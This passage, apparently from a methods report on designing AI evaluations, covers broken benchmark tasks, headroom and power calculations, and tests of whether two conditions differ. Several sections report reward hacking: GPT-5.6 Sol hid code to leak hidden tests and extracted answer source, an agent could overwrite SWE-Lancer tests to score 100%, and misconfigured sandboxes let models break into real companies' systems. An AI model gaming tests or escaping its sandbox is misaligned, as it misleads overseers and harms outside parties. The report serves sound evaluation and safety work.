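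OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. It used GPT-5 to question three models from different developers about each task, and each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. A laboratory can plant a few nearly impossible tasks like this one, since a model that passes them probably has information it should not have.

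OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. It withdrew that advice in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, working five to a task, counted 249, or 34.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged, so the estimate leaves out any broken tasks the filter missed.

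Models can pass some of the broken tasks. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and no model could reach 80% if 30% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete work passes, and the engineers picked this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. In others, a model may have guessed or remembered the missing requirement. A high score can therefore reflect both wrong work that passed and correct work that failed, and it doesn't show how much there is of each.

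*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, had warned against the benchmark the day after OpenAI recommended it. Its writer had used the language model Claude to help audit 100 randomly chosen tasks. The post calls lenient tests the most common fault, but later says the same about task descriptions that demand details the tests don't check. In one task, the tests required the agent to reproduce a bug. A commenter who audited the whole set considered 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Neither audit is as well documented as OpenAI's, but a random sample can find lenient tests that a sample of failures would miss.

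### FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The group said it would complete a human review before publishing new scores.

The corrected version appeared on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of problems. The change log lists 135 corrections and 12 removals among the original 350 problems. The hardest tier had 19 of its 50 problems changed, no higher a share than the rest.

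The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news aggregator's summary of Epoch's posts. Wrong answer keys would produce this pattern if they affected all models about equally. A laboratory that only wants to compare two models can therefore tolerate more errors of this kind than one that wants to know how good a model is. But the laboratory comparing models has to check that the errors affect both about equally, because Crayton's formula shows how easily unequal errors reverse a ranking.

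### GPT-5.6 Sol: one model, three results

Even sound tasks can give an inconclusive result if the agent finds a way around them. In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

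| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

None of these treatments is satisfactory. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for the exploit. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and the highest is also well beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks.

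These transcripts are weak evidence about whether GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than earlier models, because it could have produced them either way. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that a horizon of 11.3 hours would put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A horizon of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

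METR was right to reject the 11.3 hours its standard method produced, because that method works best when cheating is rare. Reporting the number would have made the result comparable with earlier ones only in form. However, METR's post doesn't mention a preset limit on how much cheating would make a measurement unusable. A laboratory can set one in its pilot by scoring the results twice, counting cheating first as failure and then as success, and continuing only if the conclusion stays the same.

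How cheating is scored can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A solves 40% of tasks honestly and cheats on another 20%, while model B solves 45% honestly and cheats on another 5%. B leads by five percentage points if cheating counts as failure, but A leads by ten if it counts as success.

Researchers can often remove the shortcuts once they have seen them. While revising CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues became suspicious because agents always passed one type of attack. The agents could reach the target server directly from the same network, and success rates fell by 10% once the team blocked that route. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a preprint on agents trying to improve published machine-learning results, describes a pilot on unmodified code that exposed shortcuts, which its protocol then closed. In the main study, a separate agent computes every score on data that the tested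 agent can't reach, and another reads each transcript for signs of gaming. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats, so a laboratory should repeat step 6 after rewriting either.

### Isolation

A sandbox has to keep agents away from the answers. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, stored its tests in a password-protected file that agents could overwrite without the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

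The sandbox also has to keep agents out of other people's systems, and in 2026 several misconfigured tests let agents break into those of real organisations. Such a test is invalid as well as dangerous, because an agent that attacks a real company is no longer solving the puzzle the researchers set. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company told models in its prompts that they had no internet access when they did. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that supplied the environment had noticed, although the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day. The review covered 141,006 runs.

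By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed these tests under new conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards to do the following:

- Run tests in a hardened sandbox without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to break out, under close supervision, before the real runs begin.
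- Confirm that each challenge is solvable.
- State in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed, as instructions and not as claims about the environment.
- Monitor each run continuously, and end it if the model goes outside those limits.

The third condition, step 1 of the validity gate, is also a safety measure here because agents often look for another way to finish when a target is offline or a task is impossible. That makes them more likely to leave the permitted area.

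Verifying the sandbox before every evaluation amounts to a gate with a hard stop. The escape test is less definite because Anthropic asks for lengthy testing but doesn't say how many attempts are enough. If a model fails to escape in 100 attempts, the true escape rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 30 escapes in 1,000 runs, so testers also need the monitoring.

The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* reports that no independent regulator checks whether the test environments are safe, and that evaluators work under contract to the companies whose models they test. During a month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged over 10% of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that models could game, and reinstated them only after repairs. But it also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed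 valid warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. This is a reason not to let reviewers override a failed isolation check until someone has found and fixed the cause.

### What these rates mean for a new test

These audits don't show how likely a new test environment is to be broken. Zhu and colleagues chose popular benchmarks, and OpenAI started from tasks that models failed or that a filter had flagged. The auditors also disagreed about what counts as broken, and their estimates for SWE-bench Pro ranged from 15% to 34%. A new environment could be better than these benchmarks because its makers know about the earlier mistakes, or worse because nobody has used it yet.

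The audits also came after others had relied on the scores. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, announced that it would use the benchmark in its public dashboard of AI progress. OpenAI later withdrew its support for the benchmark. The analysis firm Artificial Analysis had removed it from its coding index in mid-June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

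Careful review before release doesn't guarantee a sound test either. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and at least 16% of the 500 it kept were still faulty. Reviewers in the later audit knew where to look because they had the results of 64 attempts by a strong model on each problem. A laboratory can do this on a smaller scale by running a strong model several times on its pilot tasks and examining every task that it always fails. It should also examine some that the model always passes, because lenient tests are likely to be among them.

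Thorough audits take a lot of work, however. Six reviews for each of 138 problems is at least 828, more than the 800 verdicts in the laboratory's main run. Language models can do some of this work. OpenAI's investigator agents found four-fifths as many broken tasks as the engineers did, so such agents could screen all 400 tasks while people check a random sample of the results.

The required sample size depends on how many broken tasks the laboratory can tolerate. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a random sample of 20 will almost certainly include at least one. If 5% are broken, a sample of 20 will contain none of them 36% of the time. Finding no faults in 20 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, and the laboratory would need about 60 clean tasks to lower that limit to 5%.

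## Headroom: experiments whose scores could not move

Once its tasks and graders pass the validity gate, the laboratory can ask whether the scores have room to move. Suppose it wants to know whether some further training removes 60% of a model's errors. A model that starts at 50% would rise to 80%, and one that starts at 95% would rise to 98%. With a false-positive rate of 5% and power of 80%, each arm needs about

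$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

tasks, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates before and after the training. That is 36 tasks per arm for the first model and 585 for the second, although the training does the same thing to both. If $e$ is the baseline's error rate, the formula for a 60% cut in errors simplifies to

$$n \approx \frac{30.5}{e} - 25.3.$$

Near the ceiling, then, the experiment needs about 30 failures from the baseline, and a better baseline takes longer to produce them.

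| Baseline | After the training | Tasks per arm | Expected baseline failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 36 | 18 |
| 80% | 92% | 127 | 25 |
| 90% | 96% | 280 | 28 |
| 95% | 98% | 585 | 29 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 3,027 | 30 |

The laboratory's 400 tasks are enough for this effect only if the baseline solves less than about 93% of them.

Scores vary less near the 100% ceiling than in the middle of the scale, so it takes about 137 tasks per arm to tell 85% from 95%, compared with 389 to tell 45% from 55%. But a treatment that adds ten points in the middle of the scale usually adds far fewer near the top. The laboratory should therefore base its headroom mark on the size of the effect it expects at its current baseline.

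The same table works for floors if the treatment is meant to lower a score. If training removes 60% of a model's successes at a dangerous task, detecting the drop takes 36 tasks per arm from a baseline of 50% and 585 from a baseline of 5%. If the treatment is meant to raise a score, a low baseline is a problem only when the treatment can't lift the score well above the floor. Detecting a doubling takes about 78 tasks per arm from 20%, 432 from 5% and 2,315 from 1%. But a treatment that fixed 60% of failures would raise a 5% baseline to 62%, which a handful of tasks would reveal.

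### A laboratory trial with nine successes

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a randomised trial whose scores hit such a floor. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. One group had the internet without language models, and the other also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

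The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so access to models could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The team had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a difference that 75 people per group would detect with 90% power. With the actual baseline, they calculate a power of about 36% if models double the odds of success and 73% if models triple them. A finding of no difference is then only about 1.5 times as likely if models have no effect as if they double the odds, so it barely distinguishes between those two possibilities. It is somewhat better evidence against a tripling, with a ratio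 of about 3.5.

A pilot of the main outcome would probably have caught this. Suppose 20 novices had first tried the core tasks without models, and the team had agreed to stop and redesign the trial if at most one succeeded. That pilot would have stopped the trial 62% of the time if the true success rate was 6.6%, and 9% of the time if it was the planned 18.8%. With 40 novices and a threshold of at most four successes, those figures would have been 88% and 11%. But either pilot would have taken the same eight weeks as the trial, the larger one would have needed more than a quarter as many participants, and neither would have provided useful evidence on whether models help.

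But a failed pilot would have forced a different design. With a baseline of 6.6%, the trial would have needed about 270 people in each group to detect the planned ratio between them.

Hong and colleagues call the trial underpowered and say that the protocols may have been harder for novices than expert consultation and pilot testing had suggested. In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% and 27%, which were also too high. Hong and colleagues suggest running larger pilots or giving participants more time.

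Some of the problem was visible well before eight weeks. Participants had to pass a pipetting test before starting the other tasks, and so few passed at first that the team added an easier standard on the second day. A two-day pilot with a few novices would have been enough to discover this. For growing cells, the plan assumed a 53% success rate without models, close to the 55% seen in the trial. The shortfall came from the other two core tasks, so piloting DNA assembly alone might have revealed most of the problem in less time.

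### Using a finer measure

After the trial, the team pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The team also split four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with language models was ahead at 21 steps. For each task, the estimated probability that language models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%.

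These results suggest a modest benefit that the main outcome was too coarse to detect. They are weaker evidence than a planned test because the team turned to the pooled model after seeing how few people had finished. The preregistered plan included a milestone for each task, but the milestones came too late in the protocols to capture most early progress. Someone who gets two steps further and then fails has still not made a virus, so a developer worried about misuse has to decide how much those steps matter.

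Another finer measure is the probability a language model gives to the right answer. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, a single-author preprint, Huang (2026) used it on GPT-2 small, an old and very small model. Huang switched off attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words, and measured how much performance fell. The intact model scored 0.0% on an arithmetic task and 99.5% on a task that required it to repeat a word from earlier in the text. The arithmetic score could not fall at all, and the copying score would fall only if the right word was no longer the model's most probable answer.

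The log probability of the right answer changed on both tasks. Switching off one of the five heads most important for copying lowered it by an average of 0.41 on copying, which cut the right word's probability by about a third, and by about 0.27 on arithmetic. If Huang had relied on accuracy, any damage to copying would have looked specific to copying, because accuracy on arithmetic could not fall any further. Log probability gave only weak evidence that the damage was specific, and a larger rerun gave less.

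A second small model, DistilGPT2, was also at the floor on arithmetic, but it was not at the ceiling on copying, which it did correctly 90.0% of the time. Log-probability can also change without making a practical difference. On arithmetic, GPT-2 small typically gave the right answer a probability of about 0.06%, and a user wouldn't notice if that fell by a quarter.

Even a continuous measure can have less room than it appears to. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, another single-author preprint, studies probes, which are simple statistical models that predict some quantity from a network's internal activity. If the prediction is good, researchers say that the network represents the quantity. Garg argues that a probe's score means little until researchers know two other numbers. The floor is how well simple inputs already predict the quantity, and the ceiling is how well anything could predict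 it from the full input. If $R^2$ is the share of variation that the probe explains, the share of headroom it recovers is

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The headroom can vanish in two ways. In the first, which Garg calls weak target sensitivity, the quantity stops depending on the hidden variable the network is supposed to work out, so the floor rises to the ceiling. In the second, weak identification, the input no longer reveals the hidden variable, so the ceiling falls towards the floor.

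Garg tested this on small networks that combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies correctly, a network has to infer how much the true effect varies between them. When Garg moved the largest network to noisier studies, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of headroom recovered was 78% before and 82% after, so most of the drop came from the data. Outside such controlled settings, researchers have to estimate the ceiling, which makes the calculation less certain. If they estimate it too low, the network looks better than it is.

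Both problems can affect the laboratory's agent tasks. If a model can guess the answer from the wording of a task, its score hardly depends on its skill as an agent. Impossible tasks lower the highest achievable score, as do graders that reject correct work. If 30% of the tasks are impossible, a baseline that scores 68% can improve by only two points.

### Writing harder items

The preprint *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tests whether models notice that an engineering problem is impossible. Each problem gives a load on a steel beam or a speed for a spinning disk, set at a known percentage above or below the limit at which the beam collapses or the disk bursts. A model should reject problems above that limit. The percentage sets the difficulty, because a load 30% over the limit is easier to catch than one 0.3%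 over.

A pilot of 260 trials showed a ceiling at the smallest margin, so the team added items with margins down to 0.01%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol still rejected all 70 impossible problems in the two sets, and GPT-6 Astra rejected 69. The study therefore shows that these models can detect violations of 0.01%, but not how much smaller a violation they could detect. Items near the smallest violation a model could detect were more informative. On a later, denser set, Claude Fable 5.1 rejected none of the six beams that were 0.03% over the limit and all six that were 0.1% over.

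Making items harder can also change what they measure. In the main set, every impossible beam that exceeds its limit by 3% or less would be possible for some values that round to the printed numbers. A model that accepts such a beam may have missed the violation, or may have sensibly treated the data as approximate. In later experiments, Yang and Wang addressed this by stating that all values were exact. A laboratory that makes its tasks harder should therefore repeat the validity check.

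Choosing harder tasks by looking at one arm's failures biases the comparison. If a laboratory keeps only the tasks that version A failed in the pilot, version B will look better on them even if the two are equally good overall. Choosing tasks that a third model fails, or tasks that take people longer, avoids much of this bias.

For some tests, hard items take a lot of work to add. METR's time-horizon suite has 228 tasks, and only five take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. A model that solved three of those five could have a true success rate on such tasks anywhere between about 15% and 95%. That range is too wide to tell whether the model's time horizon is above or below 16 hours, and METR treats measured horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. Running the same tasks more often would not help much. The suite needs more long tasks, and someone has to measure how long each one takes a person.

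### Choosing a different model

A laboratory studying a method rather than a particular model can test the method on a model whose score has room to change. Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, studied robots that choose between candidate actions by predicting what each would lead to. Before collecting their main data, they decided to use only those categories of one benchmark in which every model succeeded between 30% and 90% of the time. Two categories qualified. This headroom gate excludes categories where any model scores too close to either end of the scale, and a laboratory could apply it with a short run of each model.

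Yang and Wang also chose models for their headroom, but their experiment still could not succeed. They wanted to know whether models reject more impossible problems when they mark each answer separately as solved or unsolvable instead of giving one verdict for the whole problem. They picked Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6-Luna because these had missed many impossible problems under the ordinary prompt. But in the main comparison, both formats came with a reference sheet that listed the limit and whether the load or speed exceeded it. With the sheet, models rejected 79 of 80 impossible problems under the single verdict and 80 of 80 under separate verdicts.

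The plan required a lead of at least 20 percentage points, but the single verdict scored 79 out of 80, so the largest possible lead was 1.25 points. The team's simulations had given an 87% chance of success if separate verdicts gained on a quarter of the comparisons and the quality checks passed. That assumed the single verdict would get at least a quarter of the comparisons wrong, but the team had measured headroom with a different prompt. Twenty calls with the single verdict and the sheet would have shown the problem, since a model that rejects 79 out of 80 would score at least 19 out of 20 about 97% of the time.

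Changing the model also changes what the result applies to. A training method that removes 60% of a weak model's errors may do nothing for a strong one, whose remaining errors could have other causes. Changing the model therefore doesn't suit a laboratory that has to choose between A and B themselves.

### Screening an expensive method with cheap ones

Headroom can also decide whether a new method is worth building. Kumaresan (2026), in *Knowing in Advance When an Evolutionary Outer Loop Will Not Help*, a single-author preprint, proposes a gate for evolutionary search, which creates many variants of a network, keeps the best and repeats the process over many generations. Such a search commonly costs 100 to 1,000 times as much as the ordinary training inside it. Before writing any of it, the researcher runs several cheap methods and scores them on the measure that the final paper will use.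 The recovery is

$$R = \frac{s}{G},$$

where $s$ is the gain from the best method that needs only a single calculation, and $G$ is the largest gain from any cheap method tried. If $R$ is at least 90%, the researcher skips the search.

In the main case, the search was meant to find the best small set of weights to retrain. A single calculation picked a set that gained 0.324 on the study's measure, while retraining everything gained 0.302. $R$ was about 1, or 0.95 on a stricter measure, so Kumaresan did not build the search. The gate took 50 to 70 hours on one graphics processor, and the search would have taken an estimated 400 or more. The gate therefore used at most about 18% of the time the main run would have needed, slightly below the 22% at which the pilot in the worked example stopped being worth running.

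The other evidence is thinner. An evolutionary search built earlier in the same project lost to randomly chosen weights, scoring 0.805 against 0.906 in two runs. A separate project by Kumaresan found no detectable gain from evolution. A screen on choosing worked examples for a prompt gave 97% in a single run, so the search was skipped there too. The only case with a low $R$ (0.004) was an artificial problem in which evolution won after the researchers supplied part of the solution. No case fell between 0.004 and 0.95, and Kumaresan describes the 90% mark as a convention.

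The formula has a more basic weakness. $G$ is the best result among the low-compute methods, so if a single calculation beats the others, $R$ equals 1 whatever a compute-intensive search might have achieved. According to the preprint, a false pass, in which $R$ is below 90% and the search still fails, would refute the rule. A false stop, in which $R$ is above 90% and the search would have won, goes undetected unless somebody builds a few of the searches that the gate rejects.

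The screen for worked examples handled this better, because it compared the low-budget method with random search given the same budget as the evolutionary search. *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages* (2026), a preprint on systems that must keep working when their visual input cuts out, used another kind of upper limit. Before training a model to choose between five fixed rules, the team calculated how well a near-perfect chooser would do. It scored 0.849 and the best single rule scored 0.840, a gain of 0.009 when the team required 0.10. This limit covers only the five existing rules, so a model that invented a sixth could exceed it. In a later pilot, though, one training method changed none of the 787 decisions checked, and the team's own fixed rule completed 95 of 96 runs, which left almost nothing to improve.

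Upper limits like these are easy to overestimate. Gao and colleagues ran each of 16 candidate actions once and found that always picking the best outcome would add about ten percentage points to the average success rate. When they picked the best action using three runs and scored it on a new one, the gain was 0.9 points. Most of the apparent headroom came from luck after the action was taken. In later measurements on another benchmark, with 17 runs per action, between 24% and 66% of the apparent headroom was usable across three models. A team that uses the best of many noisy scores as its upper limit should rescore the winner on new runs before deciding that an expensive method has room to help.

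### When the ceiling is the answer

Sometimes a score near 100% answers the question. If the laboratory only needs an agent that completes at least 90% of routine jobs, 29 successes in a row are enough to rule out a lower rate at the usual 5% level. If A and B both pass this test, the laboratory can choose the cheaper one without knowing which is better.

An equivalence test with wide bounds shows little when both models score near the ceiling. Suppose a laboratory counts two models as equivalent if their scores are within ten points, and that A solves 98% of 400 tasks and B solves 97%. The 90% confidence interval for the gap is about −1 to 3 points, so the two count as equivalent. But any two models that solve over 90% of the tasks are within ten points of each other. B also makes 50% more errors than A (12 against 8), which may matter if each error is expensive. Near a ceiling, the laboratory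 needs to set its bounds in errors rather than points.

In Yang and Wang's study, a score at ceiling answers the research question. Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 impossible problems when it had to give a full solution with a single verdict, but rejected all 40 when asked only whether the load or speed was possible. It also accepted all 40 of the possible problems, so it was not simply rejecting every problem. These results show that the model can judge feasibility, and a harder set of problems was not needed to show it. GPT-6-Luna, by contrast, rejected at least half of the possible disks when asked for full solutions.

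A developer can also learn about a model from a score of 0% on a dangerous task, provided that a skilled person can complete the task with the same tools and time. If the skilled person also fails, the score is evidence about the task.

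## Distinctness: measuring whether the conditions differ at all

Even a valid test with plenty of headroom can't separate two models that do the same thing. The gap between two arms' average scores can never exceed the *total variation distance* between their outputs. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two arms give to any set of outputs. If 14% of A's replies contain a table and 1% of B's do, for example, the distance is at least 0.13. For any score between 0 and 1,

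$$|\bar{s}_A-\bar{s}_B| \;\le\; TV(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P_A(x)-P_B(x)|,$$

where $P_A(x)$ is the probability that A produces output $x$. The gap is largest when every output that A produces more often than B scores 1 and every other output scores 0. It then equals the distance.

The laboratory can put an upper limit on the gap between A and B's scores without estimating any probabilities. It runs A and B on the same tasks and counts how often their outputs match. If the outputs are identical on 96% of tasks, A and B score the same on those tasks. Even if A succeeds and B fails on all the others, the gap is only four percentage points.

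The laboratory cares about gaps of at least ten points, so it would already have its answer. The argument for a hard stop is that no verdict from the graders could change its decision. A researcher can reasonably argue after most failed checks that the main run might still work, but after this one they could only dispute whether the team counted the matches correctly.

The count of matching pairs has to cover everything the graders see. If they inspect the files an agent leaves behind as well as its final message, a pair matches only when both the files and the messages are identical. Twenty matching pairs are too few to rule out a mismatch rate of 10%. Counting matches needs no graders, so the laboratory can compare many more pairs.

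The bound also limits only an average, so a mismatch on 1% of tasks can matter a great deal if one rare failure does a thousand times as much damage as an ordinary one. A team worried about such failures should score the damage directly. The bound then grows with the range of that score.

### Distance within and between arms

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two runs of A rarely match word for word. A and B could then produce different text on every task even if both names point to the same weights. The upper limit from exact matching rises to 100 points and becomes useless, so the laboratory has to compare the difference between the arms with the ordinary variation inside each:

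1. Choose a measure of distance and a margin before the pilot.
2. Run each arm several times on every pilot task, with the same settings.
3. For each task, average the distances between pairs of outputs from the same arm, and separately between pairs from different arms.
4. Average the excess over all tasks, and stop if it is below the margin.

With $\bar{d}_{AA}$ and $\bar{d}_{BB}$ for the average distances within the arms and $\bar{d}_{AB}$ for the average between them, the excess is

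$$\Delta = \bar{d}_{AB} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar{d}_{AA}+\bar{d}_{BB}\big).$$

Five runs per arm give ten pairs within each arm and 25 between them. If the averages are 0.20 within A, 0.24 within B and 0.31 between the two, the excess $\Delta$ is 0.31 − 0.22 = 0.09, where 0.22 is the mean of the two within-arm averages. The laboratory can estimate how large an excess chance alone could produce by shuffling the labels A and B within each task and recalculating $\Delta$ many times. The laboratory still needs the margin, because with enough runs even a trivial difference will exceed what shuffling produces.

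*Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Snewin and colleagues, 2025) applies a rule of this kind to a network whose members run language models on their own computers for paying users. A member might secretly run a different model from the one it advertises, much like the laboratory's loading error. The researchers, some of whom work for organisations behind the network, asked three models 20 factual questions, 25 times each. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Their rule treats two models as different if the distance between their average embeddings is more than three times the sum of the scatter within each model's answers.

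The reported distances are 32 to 65 times the largest scatter, but the distance covers the whole list of numbers, while the scatter is the typical variation in a single number. Measured over the whole list, the scatter is about 39 times larger, and the average distances are only about 0.6 to 1.3 times the largest scatter. The models probably do differ, since chance would separate two averages of 25 answers from the same model by only about 0.07, and the measured distances were 0.16 to 0.31. But the reported ratios exaggerate how easily anyone could tell individual answers apart. The excess $\Delta$ avoids this problem because it measures every distance the same way.

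### Exact match, embeddings, classifiers and judges

The choice of detector determines what the laboratory can conclude when it finds no difference.

| Detector | What "no difference" shows | What it tends to get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Scores can't differ by more than the share of mismatches | Counts a reworded answer as different |
| Embedding distance | Little, unless the detector has passed a positive control | Reacts to style, and can miss a new idea in a familiar form |
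| Trained classifier | Little, unless it has passed a positive control | Misses real differences if it is weak |
| Blinded judge | Little, unless the judge has passed a positive control | Misses subtle or rare differences |

A trained classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to guess which arm produced an output. If the test set has equal numbers from both arms and the classifier's error rate is $e$, then

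$$TV(A,B) \ge 1-2e.$$

If a classifier is wrong 10% of the time, the distance is at least 0.8. If it is wrong half the time, we learn only that the distance is at least zero, which is always true. A classifier can therefore prove that two arms differ, but not that they are too similar to be worth comparing, which exact matching can prove.

A blinded judge is a person or language model that doesn't know which arm produced which output. In one simple test, the judge sees two outputs from one arm and one from the other and picks the odd one out, which a random guess would get right a third of the time.

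People can be poor at telling apart text from two sources. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024), two machine-learning researchers sorted 100 passages by which of two web datasets they came from. They had studied examples beforehand but got 63% right on average, while a small classifier got 88%.

### How a weak detector causes a false stop

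In a later revision of a paper first posted in December 2024, Mansour and Heckel trained classifiers to tell apart the replies of several well-known models. A classifier with 160 million parameters had an error rate of 48.7% on replies from DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is within the range of chance for a test with only 400 replies from each model. A much stronger classifier, built on a model with 8 billion parameters, had an error rate of 30% on the same task.

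By the formula above, the first result implies a distance of at least 0.03 and the second a distance of at least 0.40. Both results came from the same models, so the difference came from the detector. A laboratory with only the small classifier might have concluded that the two models were too similar to compare, even though its result was consistent with a distance of 0.40 or more.

Suppose the gate uses 40 new outputs, 20 from each arm, and the classifier has to identify at least 26 correctly. A classifier that guesses would pass 4% of the time. If the measured error rates are accurate, the small classifier would stop a comparison of these two models 94% of the time, and the strong one would stop it 19%. Both gates have the same pass mark and the same number of tasks, so the calculations for headroom checks would not have revealed the problem.

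Distinctness also depends on the prompts. Mansour and Heckel had used prompts from OpenHermes, a collection for training assistants, but both classifiers told the models apart more accurately on prompts from two other collections. Mansour and Heckel hypothesize that DeepSeek's training data may have included GPT-4o's replies to OpenHermes prompts. They did show that such training can make models harder to tell apart. After they trained a Qwen model on GPT-4o's replies to 30,000 prompts, the strong classifier's accuracy at distinguishing the two fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. A laboratory should therefore measure distinctness on the kind of task it will use in the main run, especially if the arms share training data.

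A detector needs a positive control before its failure to find a difference can justify stopping the main experiment. The laboratory can make one by taking outputs from condition A and replacing a random tenth of them with outputs from an obviously different model. The distance between the original and altered sets is then at most 0.10, which is the smallest distance that could produce a ten-point gap in scores. This is a hard test because even the best possible classifier would be wrong about 45% of the time and would need over 600 test outputs to beat chance reliably. In most studies worth running, the conditions are further apart than this, since only some of the differences between outputs affect the score. The laboratory can replace a larger share of the outputs to find the smallest distance its detector can detect.

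*Before the Choice* (2026), a preprint on whether language models internally represent options they don't choose, shows what to do when the control fails. A probe used to identify the unchosen option from the model's internal activity was right 47.9% of the time, no better than guessing. As a positive control, the probe was also used to identify a known item from twelve candidates. It was right 39.9% of the time, below the preregistered requirement of 80%. The preprint therefore treats the first result as inconclusive rather than as evidence that the model lacks the representation.

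### How similar are models' outputs?

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues measured how much language models repeat themselves and each other. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 replies to each. They measured the similarity between the replies' embeddings, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's replies to the same prompt was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

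DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o had a similarity of 0.81, although the strong classifier could usually tell their replies apart on other prompts. That figure means little without the similarity among each model's own replies, which was often just as high. Two models can make the same points in recognisably different ways, or give mostly the same replies and differ on the rest.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, a 2026 preprint by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, questions the use of unrelated prompts as a baseline. Replies to unrelated prompts have a median similarity of about 0.11, but they differ in topic, vocabulary and format, so almost any two replies to the same prompt will look similar by comparison. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe random pairs as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of replies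 that answered the same prompt with different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

Some of the effect remained, since the original paper's same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that the published evidence doesn't establish the homogeneity, not that it is unreal. In new data from 15 models, 80.5% of metaphors about time compared it to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so a laboratory that piloted on time alone would underestimate how much its arms differ.

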